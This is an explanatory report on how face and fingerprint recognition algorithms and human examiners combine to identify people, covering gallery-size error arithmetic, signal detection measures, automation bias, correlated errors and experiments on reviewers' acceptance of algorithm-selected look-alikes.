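# Compounded Errors and Automation Bias When Algorithms and Human Examiners Identify People

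## How algorithms and examiners identify people

Biometric identification recognizes people by physical features, chiefly the face and fingerprints. Police forces, border agencies and forensic laboratories divide the work between software and staff. An algorithm compares an image or print of an unknown person (the probe) with a database of known people (the gallery) and selects the entries that most resemble it. A person then decides whether any of those entries comes from the same individual as the probe. About a tenth of police departments in the United States use face recognition, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and New York's police made 2,878 arrests with it in their first five years of using it. According to the same report, at least nine wrongful arrests tied to a misidentified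 face had been documented in the country by March 2026.

Agencies rely on human reviewers to stop such errors. Whether reviewers can do so depends on what they see and how it is presented, so this section first explains how a search works.

### From probe to action

Suppose a shop camera films a theft and an investigator saves one frame, called the probe. Software finds the face in the frame, aligns it to a standard position and passes it to a neural network, which converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters, usually tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of the same person yield a high similarity score and pictures of different people yield a low one. The people in a police gallery do not need to have appeared in the training data, because the network has learned to describe faces in general.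 The system scores the probe's template against the stored template of every gallery photograph.

Scores from different algorithms have no common scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of these algorithms, and its talk *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) compares four of them on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 gave 6803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118 but was a failed match. A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs. It is also not a probability. FAS warns that the confidence levels some systems print beside a match may not correspond to the true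 chance that the match is right.

The system's owner chooses a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Grother illustrates the two usual arrangements with one set of eight scores, from 3.142 down to 0.016. In an investigative search, the system returns a ranked candidate list with a fixed number of entries, here all eight, whatever their scores. With a threshold of 3.0, it returns only the first. Engineers call the system "lights-out" if the agency acts on that result without any review.

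A search that returns a fixed number of candidates always returns somebody. When the thief is not in the gallery, all eight candidates are the wrong person, which Grother counts as a false alarm rate of 100%. The person reading the list then has to reject all eight. A score threshold avoids this problem only as long as staff don't lower it. Grother describes a workflow for Clearview AI, a company with a very large collection of faces from the internet, in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The operator may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

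The person who reads the list compares the probe with each candidate and answers "same", "different" or "can't tell". Reviewers check algorithm output quickly, often with little training, while examiners are trained for detailed forensic comparison. An examiner may spend weeks or months on a set of images, but security staff may have only seconds. Training, fatigue, screen layout and whatever else the person knows about the case also affect the answer. If the answer is "same", the candidate becomes a suspect, and the investigator may look up that person's record, show the photograph to a witness or apply for a warrant. At a border, the officer may refuse entry.

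### How a latent fingerprint search differs

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves by chance on a surface such as a glass or a door handle. It is usually partial and often smudged. Traditionally, an examiner first judges whether the print holds enough detail, then marks the points where ridges end or fork (minutiae) and submits them to an Automatic Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS). Newer systems can also extract the features without an examiner. The AFIS compares the pattern with stored prints and returns a ranked list of candidates, and the examiner usually decides whether any of them match.

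The examiner then follows a procedure called ACE-V: analysis of the mark, comparison with a candidate's print, evaluation (identification, exclusion or inconclusive) and verification by a second examiner. In biometrics, "verification" can also mean a one-to-one comparison. A latent print search therefore involves human judgement both before and after the algorithm's search, and an examiner's early reading of a smudged mark affects the list of candidates that the same examiner later receives.

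Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, an assessment for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, found convincing evidence that ridge patterns vary greatly between people, but no adequate basis for saying how rare a particular feature or set of features is. An examiner who sees a dozen points in agreement cannot look up how many other fingers share them. This matters most with a close non-match, a print from a different person that closely resembles the probe, because searching a large gallery is an effective way to find such prints.

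Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* that people have no native perceptual system for comparing fingerprints. Agencies therefore train fingerprint examiners, but many people who review faces have had no formal training, on the assumption that recognising faces comes naturally.

### Verification, identification and the size of the gallery

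Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. At a passport gate, for example, the system makes one comparison, between the traveller's live face and the passport photograph. In identification the person makes no such claim, and the system searches a gallery, often by performing a separate verification for each entry, so every entry adds another opportunity for a mistake.

A little arithmetic shows how fast the opportunities add up. Let *p* be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. If the person in the probe is absent from a gallery of *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is

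1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the expected number of false matches is *Np*. Take a threshold at which *p* is one in a million. A single passport check on an impostor then goes wrong one time in a million. A search of 10,000 entries returns at least one false match about 1% of the time, and a search of a million entries about 63% of the time. In a gallery of 12 million, the size that Grother uses for his mugshot examples, the expected number is twelve, all from a threshold that looked extremely strict at the gate. This is why, for the same level of security, identification needs a higher threshold than verification. To hold the chance of a false match at 0.3% in a gallery of 1.6 million, the formula requires a false match rate of about one in 530 million per comparison.

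The formula simplifies by treating every comparison as equally likely to produce a false match. According to NIST data reported by FAS, the top algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and mislabelled photographs can inflate the rates. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that in practice the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5. Even so, for some probes, a gallery search is far more likely to produce a false match than the average rate suggests.

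### Errors, sensitivity and criterion

An algorithm can err by matching samples from two different people, a false match, or by failing to match two samples from the same person, a false non-match or miss. NIST reports false matches as the false match rate in verification and as the false positive identification rate in identification. The latter is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one entry above the threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that as the threshold rises, false matches fall towards zero and misses rise towards 100%. A single figure such as a hit rate hides this trade-off, so for latent print algorithms NIST prefers to plot the two error rates against each other.

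People err in the same two directions. A false identification is a human decision that samples from two different people come from one person; a missed identification is the reverse. People also have something like a threshold. In signal detection theory, which Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, apply to face matching, each pair of faces produces an impression of similarity, and the viewer answers "same" when that impression exceeds an internal criterion. Two quantities then describe performance. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that the viewer calls "same" and *F* the share of different-person pairs that the viewer also calls "same". Sensitivity and criterion are

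d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher d′ means that the person tells same from different better. A negative c means a readiness to say "same", a positive c a reluctance. Three imaginary reviewers make the difference plain.

| Reviewer | "Same" on same-person pairs (*H*) | "Same" on different-person pairs (*F*) | d′ | c |
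|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

B and C make false identifications equally often, but for different reasons. B distinguishes faces as well as A does but says "same" too readily, so a warning to be careful might bring B's results in line with A's. The same warning would help C little, because C would make fewer false identifications but miss more matches, and would still be poor at telling faces apart.

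Experimenters often collect answers on a seven-point scale, from certain that two faces belong to different people to certain that they belong to the same person. They can then calculate d′ and c at each cutoff on the scale, as well as the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises sensitivity across all the cutoffs. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

### How accurate algorithms and unaided people are

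The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. FAS reports that in NIST's results as of 30 March 2026, the leading algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed one true match in 500 at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Most products are less accurate. NIST's one-to-one test covers more than 350 algorithms, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026) describes one that ranked 112th on border photographs and missed 1.08% of true matches at the same false match rate. The two figures come from different image sets, so they are not exactly comparable, but an agency cannot assume that its own product is as accurate as the leader. The best 2025 search result FAS reports, in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, was about one miss in 2,000, with a false match in about one search in 300.

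These results hold within what engineers call a capture envelope, a set of limits on factors such as pose, lighting, blur and resolution. Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the agency uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. He adds caveats, including one for twins. In one example, current algorithms given a photograph of Grother in full profile ranked his 2004 portrait first in a gallery that also contained 12 million other people.

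Misses and false matches both become more common outside mugshot search. According to FAS, the best system at mugshot search misses about one person in 30 when the gallery holds visa photographs and the probe comes from a kiosk camera. Bad exposure of dark-skinned people, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, also raises the miss rate, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False matches are more troubling because they can implicate innocent people. Grother gives the example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels that receives a high score against a different person, and police probes are often poor surveillance stills. No large collection of such stills with known identities exists, so nobody can state their error rate as confidently as the rate for mugshots.

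Unaided people are excellent at recognising familiar faces but surprisingly bad at matching unfamiliar ones. When they compare two photographs of strangers, their error rates exceed 10% in the studies that Howard and colleagues cite, and they do worse still when an algorithm has chosen the faces for their resemblance. Trained facial examiners and super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability, are more accurate. The 10% figure comes from laboratory tests that used different image pairs from NIST's, so it is not directly comparable with NIST's rates. The gap is still too wide for the choice of pictures to explain fully, and Edakoth and colleagues treat it as settled that modern algorithms meet or exceed human performance.

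### Why institutions keep a person in the process

If the algorithm is usually better, human review needs a justification other than average accuracy. Howard and colleagues argue that people can recognise when automated matching is inappropriate, and that somebody has to deal with the traveller or suspect when the technology fails. A border officer may notice a mask or odd behaviour, or know a fact that rules out the match. Agencies become less willing to do without human review as the stakes of the decision rise.

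People can also use evidence that an algorithm may ignore, such as scars and tattoos. Grother thinks people may outperform software at excluding a candidate, where one small feature that appears in only one of the images can be decisive, and at telling twins and siblings apart when the images are good enough.

In 2019 NIST reported that for at least 5% of images, a search often put the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to adjudicate. Algorithms have improved since, and the share has probably shrunk. But an agency that sends only the doubtful cases to a person is still asking that person to succeed where the algorithm, the better matcher, has failed. FAS also concludes that having a human confirm the results is not enough, because the errors occur in difficult cases that people may be unable to correct.

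### Automation bias

The reviewer may also stop acting as an independent check because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in a 1996 book chapter on automated decision aids. They described people using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of making the effort to seek and weigh information. Much of the early research was in aviation, since pilots work with systems that are nearly always right.

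That research distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a reviewer confirms a match the system has shown between the faces of two different people. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, such as when an officer fails to notice an impostor with someone else's passport because the gate raised no alert. A search can lead to the first kind of error when it returns a false match, and to the second when the true source is missing from the list.

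Complacency, a related idea, means watching an automated system less closely than one should, typically when other tasks compete for attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Still, either can occur without the other. A reviewer who approves a hundred correct matches at a glance is complacent but has made no error. Automation bias can also affect a reviewer who studies a pair closely, sees that the ears differ, and defers to the system anyway.

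A reviewer's wrong "same" after a false match does not alone prove either kind of bias. The two people may look so alike that the reviewer would have confused them without the algorithm. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to show the same pairs with and without the algorithm's verdict and compare the answers. According to Howard and colleagues, a verdict that draws attention away from the faces should lower d′, while one that makes people readier to agree should shift c and leave d′ unchanged.

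## How the errors of two checks combine

A false match becomes a false identification only if the reviewer accepts it. If an algorithm errs in 5% of searches and a reviewer errs on 2% of comparisons, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect a false identification in one search per thousand. That is correct only if the reviewer does as well on the algorithm's mistakes as on other pairs. The rule that always holds is

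P(both err) = P(algorithm errs) × P(human errs, given that the algorithm erred)

The last term is the share of the algorithm's false matches that the reviewer accepts. To measure it, an agency has to test reviewers on false matches from its own algorithm rather than on ordinary pairs of faces.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agency runs 10,000 searches for people who are absent from its gallery, and 500 of the searches (5%) return a false match. Its reviewers wrongly accept 2% of ordinary pairs of different people. At that rate, they would accept 10 of the 500 false matches.

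But the algorithm has picked each false match out of the whole gallery because it resembles the probe. If reviewers accept 20% of these look-alikes, they pass 100. That rate is realistic for untrained people, since it is close to the 21% that Edakoth and colleagues measured on the pairs their algorithms scored as most alike. If the algorithm's result also sways the reviewers and raises their acceptance rate to 30%, they pass 150. The same reviewers would still get 98% right on a test of ordinary pairs.

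A second version of the formula shows the dependence as a separate term:

P(both err) = *ah* + *ρ* √[*a*(1 − *a*) × *h*(1 − *h*)]

Here *a* is the share of pairs on which the algorithm errs and *h* the share on which the human errs, when both judge the same pairs. Simply multiplying these error rates gives *ah*. The error correlation, *ρ*, is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the two checks tend to fail on the same comparisons, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. The square root is the product of the two errors' standard deviations, and it converts the correlation into a probability.

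In the example, suppose the reviewers judge one pair from each of the 10,000 searches, including the 9,500 that the algorithm rejected. They wrongly accept 2% of those 9,500 (190 pairs) and 20% of the 500 false matches (100 pairs), so *h* is 2.9%. Multiplying *a* by *h* gives about 15 expected joint errors, but there are 100, so *ρ* is 0.23. If the reviewers accepted 30% of the false matches instead, *ρ* would be 0.34. Because both kinds of error are rare, even a correlation of 0.23 makes joint errors about seven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

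### Shared difficulty

Reliability engineers met this problem in the 1980s. They hoped that if separate teams wrote two programs for the same safety task, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, the programs would seldom fail on the same input. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

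Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs chosen independently then both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

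The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds joint failures. In a small example that Littlewood and colleagues construct, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the rates for two programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%, but the true rate is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher. This is because an input that makes the first program fail is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail on it too.

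People and algorithms may find different pairs hard. A later version of the model, by Littlewood and Douglas Miller, gives each check its own difficulty function and replaces the variance with the covariance of the two functions. The covariance is negative if pairs that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other. Both checks would then err on the same pair less often than multiplying their error rates predicts. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system without measuring it.

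For faces, the available measurement suggests the opposite. The reviewers Edakoth and colleagues tested never saw an algorithm's verdict, so their extra errors on high-scoring pairs must come from the resemblance between the faces. But the errors of the two checks overlap only partly, so each check could still correct some of the other's. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) reports that combining human and machine judgements generally improves accuracy, though not for every pairing.

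### Influence from the first check

Dependence also arises when the result of one check affects the other. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. The paper compares how often the reader misses cancers the software missed with how often the reader misses cancers the software marked. The difference between the two rates, called *t*, shows how closely the reader's success follows the software's.

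Strigini and colleagues warn that a large *t* does not prove that the software influences the reader, because both may fail on the same hard cases. In the face example, the rise from 2% to 20% is due to harder pairs, and the further rise to 30% is due to influence. An agency that knew only the 2% and the 30% could not tell how much hiding the algorithm's verdict would narrow the gap.

The model also shows where a better algorithm would help. In an illustration with made-up but realistic figures, readers miss 18% of easy cancers that the software has missed and 14% of those it has marked. The figures for difficult cancers are 90% and 40%. Easy cancers make up nine-tenths of the total, yet a tenfold cut in the software's misses on them lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut for difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Improving the software therefore helps most on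 the cases where readers depend on it. Even with perfect software, readers would still miss some of the cancers it marked.

### Later checks that reuse the first result

Suppose the agency in the worked example sends the 100 accepted false matches to a second reviewer. For all three checks to fail, the chain is

P(all three err) = P(algorithm errs) × P(first reviewer errs, given the algorithm's error) × P(second reviewer errs, given both earlier errors)

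If the second reviewer accepted 2% of the 100 false identifications, two would remain. At the look-alike rate of 20%, 20 would remain. Even 20 is probably too low, because the second reviewer sees only pairs that have already fooled one person, and these are likely to be harder than the average look-alike. If the second reviewer also knows the first reviewer's answer and endorses 90% of the identifications, 90 remain. Each file would then show that an algorithm and two people agreed, although all three results rest on the same resemblance. Blind verification, which hides the first result from the second reviewer, removes the influence of that result, but the resemblance can still mislead the second reviewer.

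### How often the person is in the gallery

The searches discussed so far were all for people absent from the gallery. An agency also searches for people who are in it, and a court or a detective wants to know what share of all its identifications are wrong. That share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of searches in which the person is in the gallery.

Suppose the agency adds 1,000 searches for people who are in its gallery. The algorithm returns the right person in 900 of them, and the reviewers accept 810 of those matches. A second agency has the same algorithm and equally good reviewers, and it also runs 10,000 searches for people who are not in its gallery. But it runs 10,000 searches for people who are, so it makes 8,100 correct identifications.

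| False matches that reviewers accept | False identifications | Share of identifications that are wrong, with 810 correct | Share that are wrong, with 8,100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 100 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 150 | 16% | 1.8% |

Reviewers who accept 20% of false matches at the second agency produce the same share of wrong identifications as reviewers who accept 2% at the first. In general, if *π* is the base rate, *f* the chance that a search for an absent person ends in a false identification, and *g* the chance that a search for a person who is present ends in a correct one, then

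wrong identifications ÷ correct identifications = (*f* ÷ *g*) × (1 − *π*) ÷ *π*

The table slightly understates the problem, because a search for someone who is in the gallery can also return the wrong person.

A police force seldom knows its base rate, because it would have to know who the people in its probes really were. The rate probably varies with the type of crime and with how many of the likely offenders the police have already photographed. A reliability figure from one agency, or from a trial with a convenient mix of cases, therefore does not carry over to another agency. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about breast screening, where fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer but trials include a much higher proportion of cancers so that they can finish in a reasonable time. They add that readers may behave differently when cancers are rarer, which would change the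 error rates.

### When the reviewer overrules a correct match

Human reviewers also reject some correct matches. If they accept 20% of false matches, reviewers at the first agency stop 400 of the 500 false matches and wrongly reject 90 of the 900 correct ones. At the second agency, they also stop 400 false matches but reject 900 correct ones. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the second agency would make fewer mistakes by accepting every match without review. The reason to keep reviewers there is that arresting an innocent person is much worse than losing a lead.

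The loss may be larger in practice. The untrained reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted only 67% of true pairs. However, nine of the twelve pairs each reviewer saw showed different people, which may have made them more likely to answer "different". At 67%, the first agency would make 603 correct identifications instead of 810. False identifications would stay at 100 but rise from 11% to 14% of all identifications.

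Automation researchers call this kind of mistake disuse, in which a person disregards an aid's judgement or gives it too little weight. Misuse is the opposite mistake, acting on the aid's judgement uncritically. Determining which mistake a reviewer has made requires a standard for how much weight the aid deserves.

### What an ideal monitor would do

Signal detection theory supplies such a standard. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed workplaces such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated subsystem watches a process and alerts a person, who then judges separately. In the same year Robinson and Sorkin proposed what is now the usual model of the person's task. The ideal monitor changes the criterion according to the system's output, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. The monitor needs less evidence from the faces to answer "same"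 after a reported match, and more after a reported non-match.

How far the criterion should move depends on how often the system's output is right. Let *q* be the probability that two samples come from one person, given what the system has reported. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 paper on decision aids, gives the best criterion when both kinds of error are equally costly:

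c* = ln[(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*] ÷ d′

If *q* is 50%, c* is zero and the monitor has no reason to favor either answer. As *q* rises, c* becomes more negative, so the monitor is more willing to say "same". The shift is larger for a person with a low d′, whose own impression deserves less weight. The monitor then accepts a share Φ(d′/2 − c*) of correct matches and Φ(−d′/2 − c*) of false ones, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

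Reviewers who accept 90% of correct matches and 20% of false ones have a d′ of about 2.1. At the first agency, 900 of the 1,400 reported matches are correct, so *q* is 64% and c* is −0.28. An ideal monitor with that d′ would accept 91% of the correct matches and 22% of the false ones, almost the same as the reviewers. At the second agency, *q* is 95% and c* is −1.36. An ideal monitor there would accept 99% of the correct matches and 62% of the false ones, making 309 false identifications instead of 100.

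A reviewer who accepts most false matches may therefore be right as often as possible. This is unacceptable in policing because the two errors are not equally harmful. To account for the difference, one multiplies (1 − *q*) ÷ *q* by the ratio of the two harms. If a false identification is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the ideal monitor at the second agency accepts 84% of correct matches and only 13% of false ones. A reviewer can approach this standard only by knowing how often the system is right in this kind of search and how the agency weighs the two errors.

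People fall short of the ideal even in simple tasks. In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked 113 volunteers to judge whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An automated aid answered first, and the volunteers knew it was right 93% of the time. They shifted their criterion toward the aid's answer, but not far enough. The aid raised their accuracy from roughly 84% to 90%, but they could have reached 93% by always repeating its answer. Their sensitivity was clearly below the aid's in two of the experiments, and the result was borderline in the third. The shift in criterion doesn't prove that people reason as the model describes, because any strategy that favors agreeing with the aid would also produce a shift.

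Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also found this shortfall in *Leaving money on the table*, where they varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Performance was always below the ideal, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

These results are compatible with the worry that reviewers trust algorithms too much. Someone can give an aid too little weight on average and still accept more of its errors than they would have made alone, because any shift towards a wrong answer makes accepting it more likely. The dot experiments also didn't include shared difficulty. The aid's mistakes fell at random, regardless of how ambiguous the image was, so the volunteers could judge those images as well as any others. But the false matches in a face search are mostly look-alikes, and a reviewer with a high d′ on ordinary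 pairs may have a much lower one on those.

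## Why people miss the algorithm's mistakes

A gallery search returns the faces that most resemble the person in the probe image. If that person is not in a gallery of a million faces, the top candidate is typically a stranger with about a one-in-a-million likeness. People rarely meet such a close lookalike in daily life, and few laboratory tests include one. Reviewers therefore compare harder pairs than those in most psychological studies of face matching, and the pairs tend to get harder as the gallery grows.

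When a face recognition system searches a very large gallery, it is likely to find some stranger's picture that shares a few features with a poor still. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses court documents to reconstruct the search that preceded Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. Investigators had a poor still from a video of a theft. The system ran two algorithms over about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driving licence photograph came ninth on one list and was missing from the other. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm listed it. Even so, the analyst found several features that the still and the expired photograph had in common.

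The selection effect misleads reviewers only if faces with high similarity scores also look alike to people, which several experiments have tested.

### Candidate lists in a passport office

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) published the first test of how well people judge candidate lists from a real agency's gallery, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They searched for photographs from Australian passport applications among more than a million passport photographs, using the passport office's own software for detecting identity fraud. For each photograph, the software returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, while in the rest all eight faces were strangers. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

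In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly in 45% of trials with adult applicants, 41% with adolescents and 39% with children. Random guessing among the nine possible answers would be correct 11% of the time.

The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff and allowed 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
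| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had worked for the office for eight years on average and made about 60 such checks a day, yet they did no better than people without this experience. Officers with longer service did no better than newer ones. This may be because reviewers rarely learn in their daily work which of their decisions were wrong. White and colleagues cite other research in which feedback improved accuracy.

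The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did. They did better because they chose fewer wrong faces, whether or not the applicant was among the eight candidates, and rejecting wrong faces is how examiners catch false matches. But there were only seven examiners, and the experiment could not show whether their accuracy came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability. Among all the passport staff, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

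These error rates were much higher than the 30% found in a 1999 experiment with line-ups of ten faces. The photographs in that experiment were taken only minutes apart, whereas those of the adult passport applicants were taken almost ten years apart. Ageing makes a true match harder to recognise, but White and colleagues argue that it does not explain the errors on lists without the applicant, because the age of the photographs affected only trials with a true match, both in their data and in earlier work. They attribute the remaining errors to the strangers on the list, whom the software had selected from a much larger collection than any human could search. Ageing may still contribute to errors on lists without the applicant, because someone who knows that a photograph could be ten years old may tolerate more difference between two strangers.

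The results also depend on how often the lists contained a true match. Half of them did, while White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Their conclusion that human error halves the accuracy of the whole system applies to the experiment's artificial mix of trials, not to the passport office's daily work.

### Whether better algorithms produce harder pairs

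The software in the passport experiment was far less accurate than current products. A better algorithm produces fewer false matches, but those that remain may be harder for a reviewer to spot. A weak algorithm can give two faces a high score because the lighting or pose is similar, and people can easily see past that. When an algorithm ignores lighting and pose, its false matches are strangers whose faces really are alike. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work in which newer algorithms made human review more difficult.

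Merino and colleagues tested people on pairs of photographs that were difficult for a modern algorithm, ArcFace. They used standard police photographs of Black and White men, selecting different-person pairs with high similarity scores and same-person pairs with low ones. They then reduced the resolution of one photograph in each pair. One hundred untrained people at a university judged 320 pairs. At the highest resolution, with 30 pixels between the pupils, they correctly judged about 68% of the different-person pairs.

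For comparison, untrained people got 88% of different-person pairs right in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose designers chose difficult pairs by human judgement. The photographs in that test were sharp, so resolution explains some of the gap. Human selection can also produce a hard test, as in the Kent Face Matching Test, where researchers picked similar-looking strangers by eye and people got 66% right.

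ArcFace did much better than people on the pairs it had helped to select. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, it correctly rejected 30 of the 32 different-person pairs (93.8%) at the best resolution, so people failed on many pairs that the algorithm got right. In an investigative search, a reviewer can therefore falsely identify a low-scoring candidate whom the algorithm would have correctly rejected at its threshold.

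Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of these mistakes. When the resolution fell to 10 pixels between the pupils, overall accuracy dropped from 66% to 51%, but average certainty fell only from 79% to 77%.

### Four algorithms at three thresholds

Edakoth and colleagues made the most direct test of whether people can catch the false matches of current commercial algorithms. They used four products with similar accuracy, each of which missed at most 1% of true matches at every threshold in the study. They set the thresholds at false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, which divided the false matches into three bands. A pair in the highest band would count as a match even for an agency that allows only one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

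The researchers made almost nine million comparisons between photographs of 2,087 people. After removing twins, they took the three highest-scoring different-person pairs from each band for each algorithm. They added three same-person pairs, so every reviewer judged twelve pairs from one algorithm. The 801 reviewers were volunteers without training in face comparison. They saw the pairs in random order, with no time limit, and rated their certainty on a seven-point scale. "Not sure" counted as "different".

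Wrong acceptance rose from 8.5% in the lowest band to 21% in the highest. The other figures in this table follow from the sensitivity and criterion that Edakoth and colleagues report for each group.

| False match rate that defines the band | All reviewers | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Algorithm C | Algorithm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
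| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

At the highest threshold, reviewers' detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79%, a drop of about one-seventh, while the share they failed to detect more than doubled. The paper's discussion section claims that detection "dropped by more than half", which does not fit these results.

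Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 in the lowest band to 1.70 in the middle one and 1.24 in the highest. The criterion (c) fell from 0.46 in the lowest band to 0.18 in the highest, which Edakoth and colleagues describe as a weaker bias towards answering "different". The reviewers probably did not become more permissive. The pairs came in random order and carried no label, so reviewers could not adopt one standard for hard pairs and another for easy ones. The researchers also used the same answers to same-person pairs to calculate c for every band, so a rise in wrong acceptances alone would lower both d′ and c. The simplest explanation is that the strangers in the highest band looked more alike.

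They also looked more alike than the strangers in the updated Glasgow test, for which an algorithm proposed faces and human judges made the final selection. People's d′ on that test was between 1.64 and 1.75, close to the result for the two lower bands and clearly better than 1.24.

The differences between algorithms were large in the highest band. Reviewers accepted 29% of algorithm C's false matches but only 16% of algorithm A's, although the two products would look equally good in an ordinary accuracy test. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this difference when they choose a product. That is sensible, but each figure is based on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the figures are a good guide to how reviewers judge those pairs, but a much weaker guide to how they would judge the same algorithm's other false matches. One or two unusually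 similar pairs could have put algorithm C in last place. Edakoth and colleagues call for a larger sample of pairs.

Other features of the design probably made the task easier than police work. All the photographs were sharp, frontal and well lit. The collection was far smaller than a police gallery and contained too few false matches above the one-in-a-million threshold to test. Reviewers also did not see the algorithm's decision. Trained examiners, however, would probably have caught more of the false matches.

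### What a stricter threshold does

A stricter threshold leaves the reviewer with far fewer false matches, though the ones that remain are harder to spot. These results are therefore not a reason for agencies to lower their thresholds.

Take a million comparisons between different people. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, the algorithm returns 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them make 85 false identifications. With a threshold 100 times stricter, the algorithm returns 10 false matches, and reviewers who accept 21% of them make about two. The number of accepted false matches falls about fortyfold:

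(1,000 × 0.085) ÷ (10 × 0.21) ≈ 40

Without any human review, it would fall a hundredfold. The reviewers' lower accuracy on the hard pairs offsets some of the gain from the stricter threshold, but most of it remains.

This calculation treats all 1,000 false matches at the looser threshold as coming from the lowest band. About 100 of them would lie in higher bands, but counting those at their own rates raises the total only from 85 to about 88. Testing only the hardest pairs in each band creates a greater uncertainty. Nine million comparisons should put roughly 8,000 pairs in the lowest band and 80 in the highest, and the researchers used the top three from each band for every algorithm. Reviewers would presumably accept fewer of the typical pairs, which would make both totals too high. The ratio of 40 holds only if they are too high by a similar factor.

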